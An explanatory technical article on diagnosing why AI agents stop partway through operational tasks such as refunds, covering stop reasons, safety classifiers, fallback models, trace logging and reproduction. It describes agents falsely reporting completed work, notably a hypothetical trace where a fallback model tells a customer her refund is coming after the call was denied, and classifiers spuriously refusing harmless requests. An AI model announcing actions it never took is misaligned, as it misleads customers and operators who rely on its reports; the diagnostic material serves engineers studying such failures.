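# AI systems that do well in conversation but stop during operational tasks: causes and diagnosis

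## What conversational tests measure and what an operational run adds

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Most people use one as a chat assistant, but companies also connect these models to other software so that they can look up an order, change a booking or refund a customer. Some of these systems converse fluently but stop partway through a routine procedure. The engineers who run them need to find out why, because fixing a badly chosen limit is very different from fixing an overcautious safety filter, and sometimes the system was right to stop and nothing needs fixing.

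A customer of a hypothetical shop asks its chat assistant whether she can return headphones she has already opened. The assistant explains well the thirty-day rule, the exception for opened goods and the few days the bank will need. The shop then connects the same model to its order system and has it process the refund. The model confirms the customer's identity, finds her order and checks it against the returns policy. The fourth step is to issue the refund, but the model stops without doing so. The customer might see an error, an apology or a friendly message that leads her to think everything is settled.

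Processing the refund is an *operational run*, a task that a system carries out in steps, with tools and set formats, rather than by answering in dialogue. The run halted at step four. A *halt* is any end to an operational run before the task is complete, regardless of cause or fault.

### What a conversational test scores

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is the best-known conversational test. A judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave each judge five minutes with both partners at once. They ran 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. When GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, played an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges took it for the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the actual people. Without the persona, they took it for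 the human in 36%.

In their five minutes, the judges mostly made small talk (61% of games) and discussed opinions, feelings and humour (50%). They tested knowledge or reasoning in 12% of games. Their reasons for a verdict were most often about linguistic style or how the conversation flowed. The machine only had to write a plausible next message, so the 73% measures how plausible its messages were.

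Preference ratings measure which answers people like. People ask a question, see two answers and pick the better one, and these choices are combined to rank the models. *RSI Arena* (2026) compares such a ranking of ten models with their results on other tests. The ranking agreed almost perfectly with WildBench, where a language model grades chat answers (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation), but hardly at all with a mathematics competition (0.10). Models that wrote longer answers also tended to rank higher (0.78). This isn't necessarily a flaw, since people may well want complete and detailed answers, and the ranking also correlated with a test of scientific programming (0.82). But people voted only on text they read, so the ranking doesn't directly test whether a model can carry out an operation such as changing a database.

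"Does well in conversation" is a loose description, because two conversational judgments can disagree. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners chose one synthetic voice over an average rival 68% of the time when asked which sounded more human, but 49% of the time when asked which they preferred in the conversation.

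### Inside one operational request

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic system as a language model plus a harness. The *harness* is the software that sends the model requests, carries out its tool calls and decides when to continue. At step four of the refund, the harness sends the model a request far longer than anything the customer typed.

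An operational run begins with the *preamble*, the fixed text sent with every request before the user's words. It consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the descriptions of the tools, and the names of connected servers that supply more tools. In customer service, the system prompt also contains rules. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists refund policies and change fees among the rules that a model must follow in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which a model serves a simulated customer. The preamble in the Turing test contained a persona, the rules of the game and some recent news, but no procedure that the model could break.

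An operational run also adds tools. The retail half of τ-bench gives the model 15 of them, seven of which can change the shop's records, according to *CAST* (2026). To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request for the harness to run a function with named arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. A *schema* formally describes the fields and types that a valid call or answer must have. The program that parses a tool call may reject the whole call over a missing bracket that a person reading a chat message would skip over. Chat tests don't check for such errors because only a person reads the output.

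The history follows the preamble and the schemas, and it grows with every step. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models that operate websites, gives a formula for this growth: if h is the history so far, a the model's tool call and o the result, the next history is h with the pair (a, o) attached. So at step four the model reads the customer's message, three of its own calls and three results. The results may include raw order records, full of codes and empty fields, that nobody wrote with a language model in mind, whereas a five-minute chat supplies a few short sentences from a person.

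The harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the request and receives the model's output with a *stop reason*, a code for why the model stopped generating. If the output contains a tool call, the harness executes it, attaches the result and sends everything again. In PersonaCUABench, the loop ends when the model calls a "finish" function or has used 100 turns. In a chat, the user keeps the loop going without noticing, by typing "go on" when an answer breaks off. Preference tests can also hide incomplete answers. One model in *RSI Arena* used up its output limit on hidden reasoning in 8.6% of its answers, and the arena's software had to send a second request for a final answer. A harness that didn't send that request would have recorded a halt.

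*Guards* are safety checks around the loop, outside the model, that can block, reroute or end the model's work. When a guard stops harmless work, it causes a *spurious trip*, a term from engineers who work with industrial interlocks, such as the switch that cuts a machine's power when someone opens its door. Some guards send a blocked request to another model, called a *fallback*, so the run may continue with a different model from the one that began it. Chat services have guards too, but a short chat gives them only a few messages to check. A run can expose every call and result to them, so even guards with a low false-alarm rate have many chances to interrupt harmless work.

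A *trace* is the ordered record of every request, response, tool call and result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only in the trace. It also notes that when models repair reported faults in software projects, their runs often exceed 40 steps.

### The arithmetic of length

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the four-step refund succeeds 96% of the time, a 40-step run 67% of the time, and a 100-step run about 37% of the time. To finish 90% of 40-step runs, a system needs about 99.7% per step. A conversational test would hardly show the difference between 99% and 99.7%, because one clumsy message in a chat does not undo the message before it.

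Treating steps as independent is an approximation that can overestimate or underestimate a run's chance of success. Huo and colleagues describe how one early misreading can spread through the steps that follow, so once step two has gone wrong, step ten is more likely to fail than p implies. A fault in the preamble is worse still, because the harness sends the preamble every time. But a model can often notice an error message and try again. If every failed step allowed one fresh attempt with the same 99% chance, the success rate per step would rise to 99.99%, and the 100-step run would succeed 99% of the time instead of 37%. Whether the harness permits that second attempt may explain much of the difference between a fragile system and a sturdy one.

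A system can also complete a task once and fail it the next time, because the model samples its output at random. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure for this, *pass^k*, which is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure from programming tests, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The estimate of pass^k from n attempts with c successes is the number of ways to choose k of the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n attempts. If the shop's refund task succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 21%. Pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures, every group of four contains a success. Pass@4 is useful to a programmer who can test four candidate solutions and keep one that works, but a shop with four customers waiting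 needs pass^4 because all four refunds have to succeed.

Pass^k also helps with diagnosis. Two systems might each complete half of their runs, over an equal mix of refunds and exchanges. System A succeeds half the time at either task, so its pass^4 is about 6%. System B always completes refunds and never completes exchanges, so its pass^4 is 50%, the same as its average. *SEATauBench* (2026) expresses this comparison as a ratio, pass^3 divided by the average success rate. B would score 1, meaning that it is perfectly consistent, even in its failures. B's results suggest a fixed cause in the task or the set-up, perhaps a broken exchange tool or a guard that blocks every exchange, while A's look more like chance.

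Here too independence needs care. Four attempts during the same server outage will fail together, and they say very little about the model.

### Ratings against completed tasks

The arithmetic above does not show that conversational ratings and task completion diverge in practice. *The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) looked for such a difference by comparing three models with human experts on written booking dialogues, spoken booking dialogues, and 53 transcribed calls to a product support line that averaged 120 turns each. At every turn the model received the real conversation so far and produced the next response, which the researchers compared with what the expert had done. On the support calls, GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, matched the experts' choice of conversational move (asking, informing, apologising and so on) with a score of 0.464, where 1 is full agreement, and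 their choice of tools with a score of 0.139. When the researchers told the model which moves or tools the expert had chosen, the quality of its responses on these calls rose by about 24%.

The study is best read as historical evidence because it left out the reasoning models that already existed in 2025. Its often-quoted correlation of 0.963 between task difficulty and the size of the gap is based on three sets of dialogues. Each turn started from the expert's conversation, so the model's mistakes could not accumulate and no run could halt. GPT-4o produced the quality scores by grading responses on criteria such as coherence and user satisfaction, so the 24% is a gain in a conversational rating.

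*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared how satisfying people found customer-service conversations with whether the customer's task had succeeded. Three people rated 150 transcripts without knowing the outcomes. Of the 40 conversations that the panel found satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed the task, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate across the whole sample. The panel's satisfaction was therefore no evidence that the refund or rebooking had gone through. The sample held more failures than ordinary use would, so the failure rate itself matters less than the match between the two figures. A language model that graded service quality, and could see the tool calls and the customer's goal, did much better. Only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, against 40% in its pool, and its ranking of 25 agents agreed closely with their real success (0.94). The information available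 to the grader seems to matter more here than whether the grader is a person or a model.

One of their experiments resembles the refund that stops at step four. It kept the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5), prompt and tools fixed and changed only run-time settings such as length limits. In the standard configuration, the model completed 67% of its tasks. With a cap of six steps it completed none, because the harness cut off every run before the action that counted. The human panel rated the capped version 4.6 out of 7 and the standard version 4.15. There were too few transcripts per configuration to conclude that people prefer the capped version, but the panel plainly did not notice that it was broken. Each message was helpful when read on its own. Such cut-offs were rare in the main comparison of 25 agents, where only 3.5% of the 1,485 failures were truncated runs and the rest ended normally but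 with the wrong result.

Other evidence ties ratings more closely to results. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of voice assistants, reports a correlation of 0.87 between measured progress on tool-using tasks and user satisfaction. That figure seems to compare averages for whole models, and a better model can satisfy more users on average even if one user's satisfaction is no guide to how a single run went. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), which covers assistants for cooking and household repairs, found that people who finished their task gave the highest ratings, but progress through the task correlated with the rating at only 0.26. *PACE* (2026) notes that cheaper tests without tools also involve planning, writing code and checking one's work, so they may predict how a model will perform as an agent. There is therefore much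 more reason to doubt ratings of conversation than short tests in general.

Conversational and operational results still differed in tests from autumn 2026. In the travel tasks of *PersonaChatBench* (2026), models differed little in how well they met a simulated user's needs (84% to 94%), but the share of requested items with a recorded choice at the end of a run ranged from 40% to 92%. In PersonaCUABench, simulated users judged 56% of 800 failed website tasks to be done when the model reported back, but 27% after they saw what had changed on the site.

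Current frontier models can complete long tasks. The strongest agents in GAUGE succeeded at 84% to 87% of their customer-service tasks, and the nine models in PersonaCUABench, working on real and replica websites, met 69% of the requirements on average when they received the original instructions. The gap between conversation and operation concerns particular systems in particular settings. On the same pool of tasks in GAUGE, the weakest agent succeeded at 28%, and Sonnet 4.5 fell from 67% to 0% when one limit was changed. If a shop's assistant stops at step four, that is evidence about the shop's own installation more than about language models in general.

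### Four sources of a halt

An AI system can stop during an operational task because of a guard, the pipeline between the model and its tools, an unfamiliar input, or the model itself.

Suppose a guard blocked the refund. If the amount was above what the shop lets software pay out without a person's approval, the halt is correct, and the repair, if any, is to bring in that person. If the customer wrote that the volume was killing her ears and a filter for violent content reacted to the word "killing", the block would be a spurious trip.

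A run can fail because of the pipeline rather than the model. Examples include the six-step cap in GAUGE, an output limit that truncates a tool call, and a harness that ends the run at the first malformed call instead of returning the error for the model to correct.

Sometimes the problem is in the order record, which may use a format from an old database or include a policy text that switches language halfway through. A model that handled every test order can still go wrong on such a record. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

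Finally, the model may stop on its own. It may decline, ask for a confirmation that nobody is there to give, or announce a refund it never issued. PersonaCUABench gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Among the cases where a model did worse for a simulated user than on the original instruction, 20.9% ended before the final step. In more than half of those, the user had asked for a draft or a review first, so the model was right to stop, but the benchmark's checker marked it down. In the rest, a little under 10% of all the cases where a model did worse, the model stopped on its own.

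A single halt can have several causes. For example, the order system might return a record in an odd format at step two, the model might misread the price at step three, and the refund tool might then reject the amount at step four. The *decisive step* is the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed. Here that is step three, although the trace ends with a rejected call, which looks like a pipeline fault. An engineer can test this by *replay*, which means running the recorded task again from a chosen step, with or without a change. The engineer would correct the price at step three and see whether the refund goes through.

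## Finding out what stopped the run

When the shop's refund halts at step four, the engineer first has to find out which component ended the run. Rewording the model's instructions won't help if the harness stopped the loop at a turn limit, or if a guard blocked the request before it reached the model. The engineer can usually identify the component from the data returned with the last step, if the harness saved it.

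Diagnosis starts with the provider's reply to the last request. A failed request returns an HTTP error with a status code in the 400s (for example, for a badly formed request or too many requests) or the 500s (for a server fault). A successful request returns a response with a stop reason. *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, distinguishes the two because only an error means that the provider could not process the request.

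The harness also records how the loop ended. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a ready-made harness, the Agent SDK, which normally ends a run with one of five types of result message. One type, `success`, means that the model finished normally. The others cover a turn limit, a spending limit, an error or cancelled request, and an answer that didn't fit the required format within the allowed retries. The message also includes the stop reason from the model's last response, which is easy to confuse with the result type. If a turn limit ended the refund, the stop reason would most likely be `tool_use`, because the model had just requested another tool, and someone who read only the stop reason would suspect the tool. After a crash, the stop reason is empty.

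### Reading the stop reason

Anthropic's own interface can return seven stop reasons. Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, can return nine, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists Bedrock's stop reasons without explaining them, so the table's meanings for the four that only Bedrock uses are inferred from their names.

| Code | Returned by | Meaning | Likely source | What to check next |
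|---|---|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | both | The model finished its message | The model itself, or no fault | Did the order record change? Is the response empty? Did the harness deny an earlier tool call? |
| `tool_use` | both | The model asked for a tool | The pipeline, if the run ended here | Did the harness run the tool, and did it reach a limit? |
| `max_tokens` | both | The response reached its length limit | The pipeline | Does the response end in half a tool call? If so, repeat the request with a higher limit |
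| `model_context_window_exceeded` | both | The request and response together filled the model's context window | The pipeline, or an unusually long input | Which tool result takes up the most space? |
| `stop_sequence` | both | The model wrote a string that the operator had set as an end marker | The pipeline | Which string was it, and does it occur in ordinary order data? |
| `pause_turn` | Anthropic | A loop of tools on the provider's servers reached its limit, by default ten rounds | The pipeline | Did the harness send the response back so that the model could continue? |
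| `refusal` | Anthropic | A safety classifier declined the request | A guard | Which policy category does the response name? |
| `guardrail_intervened`, `content_filtered` | Bedrock | A guardrail or content filter stepped in | A guard | Which rule fired, and on what text? |
| `malformed_tool_use`, `malformed_model_output` | Bedrock | The service could not parse the tool call or the output | The pipeline | How does the raw output differ from the schema? |

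OpenAI's models return different values for the most common stop reasons: `stop` instead of `end_turn`, `length` instead of `max_tokens`, and `tool_calls` instead of `tool_use`. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, gives sample values in this style in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Inside the LLM Call*.

Anthropic attributes the `refusal` code to safety classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, although the name suggests that the model itself decided to decline. When the model does decline, it writes an ordinary message, such as a polite sentence about being unable to issue the refund, and the response normally ends with `end_turn`.

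No stop code indicates that an input was unfamiliar. An order record in an odd format may lead to a malformed call, a full context window, or a wrong answer in a run that ends normally. `end_turn` is generally weak evidence that a run went well, because many failed GAUGE runs also ended normally.

### Halts that look like success

A refusal will not set off an alarm that tracks the share of replies with status codes in the 400s and 500s, which many operations teams rely on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows that a refusal arrives as an HTTP 200 response, the status for success, with `refusal` as the stop reason and often no content. In a batch job, each refused item has the result type "succeeded". If the shop ran a batch of 1,000 refunds overnight and a classifier refused 30 of them, a report built on result types would show 1,000 successes.

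Anthropic recommends that operators log an event for each refusal and each response from a fallback model, then raise an alarm on the difference between the two counts. With 30 refusals and 28 fallback responses, two refunds are probably still pending. The counting software should identify refusals by the stop reason, because the policy category can be empty even on a genuine refusal. When there is a category, it helps narrow the search for the cause. For example, `reasoning_extraction` often comes from wording in the preamble or a field called "reasoning" in a tool's schema, and Anthropic advises changing the prompt in that case instead of trying another model.

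An empty response is harder to notice, because it can carry `end_turn`, the code for normal completion. The model produces two or three tokens and no text, typically just after a tool result. According to Anthropic, a common cause is a harness that adds its own text after each result, such as "Here is the order record". The history then contains a user message after every tool call, and the model follows the pattern by ending its turn. Sending the empty response back does not help. The engineer has to remove the extra text or, if that fails, add a new message asking the model to continue. If a tool on Anthropic's servers is still waiting to run, the same extra text causes a visible HTTP 400 error instead.

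A run can also end with `end_turn` and `success` after permission rules block a tool call. When the Agent SDK denies a call, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result, and Anthropic notes that the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. In the SDK's default mode, a tool that no rule allows needs approval from a function supplied by the operator. If there is no such function, the SDK denies the call. A refund can therefore work in a demonstration where an engineer clicks "approve" but fail at night when nobody is there to approve it.

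Harness code can also return an interrupted response as a final answer. A short example in Anthropic's documentation runs the tools when the stop reason is `tool_use` and returns anything else as the final response. That is enough to demonstrate the loop, but code copied from it would treat a truncated or paused message as finished. The documentation also has a fuller version that handles the stop reasons separately. Logging streamed responses needs similar care, because the stop reason is empty in the opening event and arrives only in a later one. A logger that saves only the opening event will record no stop reasons.

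### Which model did the work

A fallback keeps a run going, but it can hide that a guard stopped the original model. With Anthropic's server-side version, the interface sends a declined request to another model within the same call, so the harness receives one response. In that response, the `model` field names the model that wrote the returned message, a `fallback` block in the content marks the point of the switch, and the `usage.iterations` list has an entry for every attempt.

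The list of attempts is the best of these to log. After a switch, the interface keeps that choice for about an hour and sends later requests in the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those responses have no `fallback` block, because no model declined on that turn. If a classifier intervenes during streaming, the opening event has already named the original model. The list is correct in both cases. However, a fallback entry shows only that the other model ran, so the engineer still has to check that the response's stop reason isn't `refusal`.

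If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal and may name a model for the harness to try directly. In that case, the classifier blocked the request, but the run halted because the fallback model lacked capacity. The fallback setting also doesn't cover model calls that a tool makes while it runs, so a subtask can stop even though the main run has a fallback.

Independent testers who evaluated Claude Fable 5 in 2026 had trouble identifying which model had answered. Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with classifiers that screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. The harness recorded the switch in a separate log event rather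 than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done which task. Through the API, which most of them used, a flagged prompt returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on a fallback.

The scores then depended on how each organisation counted refusals. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published results both ways:

| Vals AI test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
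|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18%, 2nd place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The two scores barely differ on the overall index but differ by 37.6 percentage points on the science questions, so the overall index alone would hide the effect of refusals. If both science scores come from the same runs, the difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Both scores are valid. The higher one measures what a customer with a fallback would receive, and the lower one measures what Fable 5 delivered with its classifiers active. Neither measures how well Fable 5 would have answered the questions it refused.

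Artificial Analysis, another testing organisation, included the fallback answers in its score for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks, and the combined score of 64.9 put Fable 5 in first place. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with tools, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes after starting them. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate for tasks handed to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%.

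The combined rate of 22.0% on Agents' Last Exam doesn't quite fit the other figures. It implies that only about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, whereas a 35% share would give a combined rate of about 21%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and switches differently. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% also doesn't reliably measure the effect of a switch, because the classifiers selected tasks by subject and those tasks may have been harder for any model.

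The shop faces the same choice when it reports how many refunds its assistant completes. A total that includes fallback answers is the right figure for customers. The engineer needs a separate count for the model the shop requested to see whether a guard is firing on ordinary refunds.

### What to keep for each step

The minimum record for diagnosing a halt is fairly short:

- The exact request, including the preamble. Rebuilding it afterwards is unreliable, because a harness such as the Agent SDK replaces older messages with a summary when the context window is nearly full, and early instructions can disappear in the process.
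- The model that the harness asked for, the model that answered, and any attempts in between.
- The stop reason with its details, or the HTTP error. The last step also needs the harness's result type.
- Each tool call with its arguments, and the result as the model received it, including denials.
- The start and end times, and the provider's identifier for the response.
- The versions of the system prompt, tool schemas, guard settings and harness. A provider may also retune its classifiers without any change on the shop's side, so the date matters.

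OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI supply common names for much of this. They describe a run as a tree of *spans*, which are timed records of single operations. An `invoke_agent` span covers the whole run and contains a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The conventions define fields for the requested model, the responding model, the stop reason, the number of tokens, the response identifier and the type of any error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name and version. The shop would still need its own fields for details such as the version of its guard settings.

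Message contents, the system prompt and tool definitions are optional in a trace. According to OpenTelemetry, coding assistants leave out prompts and tool arguments by default because they can contain sensitive data. With those settings, a trace of the refund would show that the model called the refund tool but not the refund amount. The shop has to turn on content capture before the run stops, because the missing data can't be recovered afterwards. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, advises companies to decide first where they may capture full content, what they will filter out, how long they will keep the content and who may read it.

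The conventions also don't set fixed names for stop reasons, as they do for common operations and providers, so a search for `length` can miss every response recorded as `max_tokens`. Searching the error field won't find refusals, because a refusal is formally a successful response.

As of late 2026 the conventions are still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June so that the group responsible could revise them at its own pace. Wang notes that on 21 August the new repository had no official release and the conventions were still labelled "Development". The monthly summaries in *OpenTelemetry News* up to October do not mention a stable release. Older recording tools may use earlier field names by default, so two programs in the same organization can label the same event differently. It is worth storing the version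 of the conventions with the trace.

### Reading a short trace

Here is a hypothetical trace of the headphone refund. The shop asked for model A and named model B as the fallback.

| Line | Time | Model that answered | Stop reason | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | A | `tool_use` | Customer lookup: identity confirmed |
| 2 | 14:02:13 | A | `tool_use` | Order lookup: headphones, 89.00, delivered 12 days ago |
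| 3 | 14:02:17 | A | `tool_use` | Policy check: refund allowed; customer's reason, "volume is killing my ears" |
| 4 | 14:02:24 | B, after a classifier declined the request to A (`general_harms`) | `tool_use` | Refund tool: harness denied the call, no approval function |
| 5 | 14:02:27 | B | `end_turn` | Message to the customer that the refund is on its way |
| 6 | 14:02:27 | none | none | Harness result: `success` |

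This log is easiest to read from the bottom. Line 6 records a success, and a dashboard that counts errors would show nothing wrong. Line 5 also has a normal stop reason, but its message is false because no line records a completed refund.

Line 4 contains two separate events. First, a classifier declined the request to model A. The newest text in that request was the policy result with the customer's remark about her ears, so that text is the first thing to test. The run then continued on model B, the fallback, which tried to issue the refund, but the harness denied the call because the shop had supplied no approval function. Model B ended the run with a message that did not mention the denial. Model B also answered line 5, with no new refusal from A, because the interface was still sending the conversation to the fallback.

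The engineer now has to ask the shop whether it wanted a person to approve refunds. If it did, the harness correctly denied the call, but the shop still has to supply the approval function and stop the model from announcing refunds that haven't happened. If it didn't, someone forgot to add a rule allowing the refund tool.

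## Reproducing the halt and isolating the part that triggers it

In the headphone refund, the engineer would first suspect the customer's remark about her ears, but the declined request also contained the system prompt, all the tool descriptions and two earlier results, any of which could have caused the block. To find the cause, the engineer has to reproduce the halt, then change parts of the run until the halt no longer occurs.

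### Repeating the run

Suppose a halt occurs in 5% of runs. If each run halts with probability p, independently of the others, then n runs in a row all finish with probability (1 − p)^n. The engineer wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one halt, so the chance of seeing none must be 5% or less:

(1 − 0.05)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

If a task halts in one run in twenty on average, 59 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one halt. A batch of 20 would contain no halt 36% of the time. When the halt rate p is small, the number of runs needed is approximately 3/p.

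| Share of runs that halt | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one halt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The halt rate is usually an estimate too. If the shop counted three halts in 60 refunds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. If it is 1%, 59 runs would probably produce no halts.

Automatic retries can make a fault look rarer than it is. Claude Code automatically retries some failed requests, and Anthropic notes that users see an error only after any applicable retries have failed. A harness that makes two retries halts only when three attempts fail in a row. If attempts fail independently and 5% of runs halt, then about 37% of attempts are failing, because 0.37 cubed is about 0.05. An engineer who logs attempts instead of halts would need about seven attempts to see the fault. Retry rules also change between versions.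 Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code ended the turn on one kind of server error that it now retries up to twice, so an update could make a halt rarer without fixing its cause.

A repeat counts only if it reproduces the same halt. For the refund, that means a `refusal` in the category `general_harms` on the request that follows the policy check. A run that times out at step two failed for a different reason and belongs in a separate count.

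The engineer should hold everything else fixed, including the preamble, the harness version, the tool results, the length limits and the account. The order system needs a test copy that resets before each run. Otherwise the first successful repeat would refund the headphones, and later runs would start with the order already refunded. If a guard blocked a single request, the engineer can resend the saved request, which uses less compute than a whole run.

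Each repeat should also use the model's full name, which keeps the version fixed. Anthropic's *Model configuration* explains that a short name such as `opus` points to whichever version Anthropic currently recommends for a provider. In autumn 2026, `opus` means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own interface and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. Each repeat should start in a new session, because a resumed session usually keeps the model it was using before, which may be a fallback.

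Even with all this fixed, the outputs will differ, because the model samples them at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Engineers who want repeatable runs often set it to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word. Some models don't allow this. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the temperature on that model has to be 1.0 or unset, and users can't turn off its reasoning, which adds more sampled text before each answer. Outputs can still differ at temperature zero, because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change how the arithmetic rounds and occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

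Repeats may also not be independent. If a request has a fallback configured, Anthropic uses a fingerprint of the text to recognise a conversation that recently fell back, so a repeat with exactly the same text may go straight to the fallback model and never test the original one. Turning the fallback off for these tests avoids this. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if its category is biology, competing AI models or the extraction of reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity or general harms. Every attempt counts against the rate limit.

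If the halt never appears, it may depend on a condition that the repeated runs left out. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems in its own use or its tests. It eventually found several separate causes, including a bug that made Claude seem forgetful and an instruction to write less. Each had affected a different share of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. These problems reduced quality rather than causing halts, but a halt can be hard to reproduce for the same reasons. The best place to start is with the account, data and software version of a user who had the problem.

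### Swapping one component at a time

Once the halt recurs at a known rate, the engineer can replace one component and count again. Some swaps change more than they appear to:

| Component | A possible swap | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Send the same request to another model | The default effort, a setting for how much work the model puts into a task: medium on Opus 5.5, high on Opus 4.8 |
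| Harness | Send the saved request through the API directly | Retries, fallbacks and the handling of long histories |
| Tools | Return recorded results instead of calling live tools | Delays and timeouts |
| Data | Use an order that went through last week | The length and language of the record |
| Account | Run the task from a colleague's account | Permitted models and connected servers |

Whether a halt can be reproduced can depend on the account, which is easy to overlook. In Claude Code, an organisation can limit which models its staff may use. If the list leaves out the fallback model, a flagged request ends in a refusal. For a colleague without that restriction, the classifier would flag the same request, but the session would continue with another model.

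A model swap can help isolate a guard, because different models may have different guards. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used this design to put harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the control. If a question goes through on Opus 4.8 but Fable 5 refuses it, the question's format or the harness is unlikely to be the cause. According to the study, its rates are a snapshot of a classifier that can change. For the same reason, an engineer should alternate between the original and the swapped version. Running all the originals on Monday and all the swaps on Tuesday would mix the effect of the swap with anything the provider changed overnight.

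One clean run after swapping a part is weak evidence that the part triggers the halt, because if the original set-up halts 40% of the time, it runs clean the other 60%.

Changing one component at a time can still mislead when two components cause the halt together. Suppose the shop tests two models in two harnesses, with 100 refunds for each combination, and counts the halts:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
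|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 5 |
| Model B | 6 | 4 |

The shop's 40 halts come from the combination of model A and harness 1. Swapping only the model cuts them to 6, and swapping only the harness cuts them to 5, so an engineer who tests just one swap could wrongly blame that part alone. Swapping both leaves 4. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the state of the other. Here, changing the harness prevents 35 halts with model A but only two with model B, and the interaction is the difference, 33. Perhaps model A writes a short sentence before each tool call and harness 1 rejects any call that doesn't come first in the response. The shop could then fix either the model or the harness.

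If the four numbers had been 40 and 20 for model A, and 30 and 10 for model B, there would be no interaction. The better harness would prevent 20 halts with either model, and the better model would prevent 10 in either harness, so both the model and the harness would need work.

### The harness comparison on ARC-AGI-3

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness it runs in. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On the same set of games, the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

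ARC Prize attributes the difference to what each harness carries from one request to the next. Its Standard harness uses the same minimal interface for every provider's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model must select what to write in visible notes, and only those notes carry over. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using its earlier work. In the cases solved with both harnesses, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and were about 3.7 times faster.

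The headline scores don't fully isolate the harness's effect, because 62.7% comes from Astra's maximum effort setting and 99.9% from the setting called "high". Changing the harness still makes a large difference when the effort setting stays the same. The scores are 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at "high".

The results at the two ends of the effort scale also make a real two-by-two comparison:

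| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter harness, partly because a model that already scores 96.7% has almost no room to improve. The score also doesn't rise steadily with effort. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at "low", worse than with no effort. Still, an engineer who saw only the Standard results might conclude that the model needed more effort, when changing the harness would help far more.

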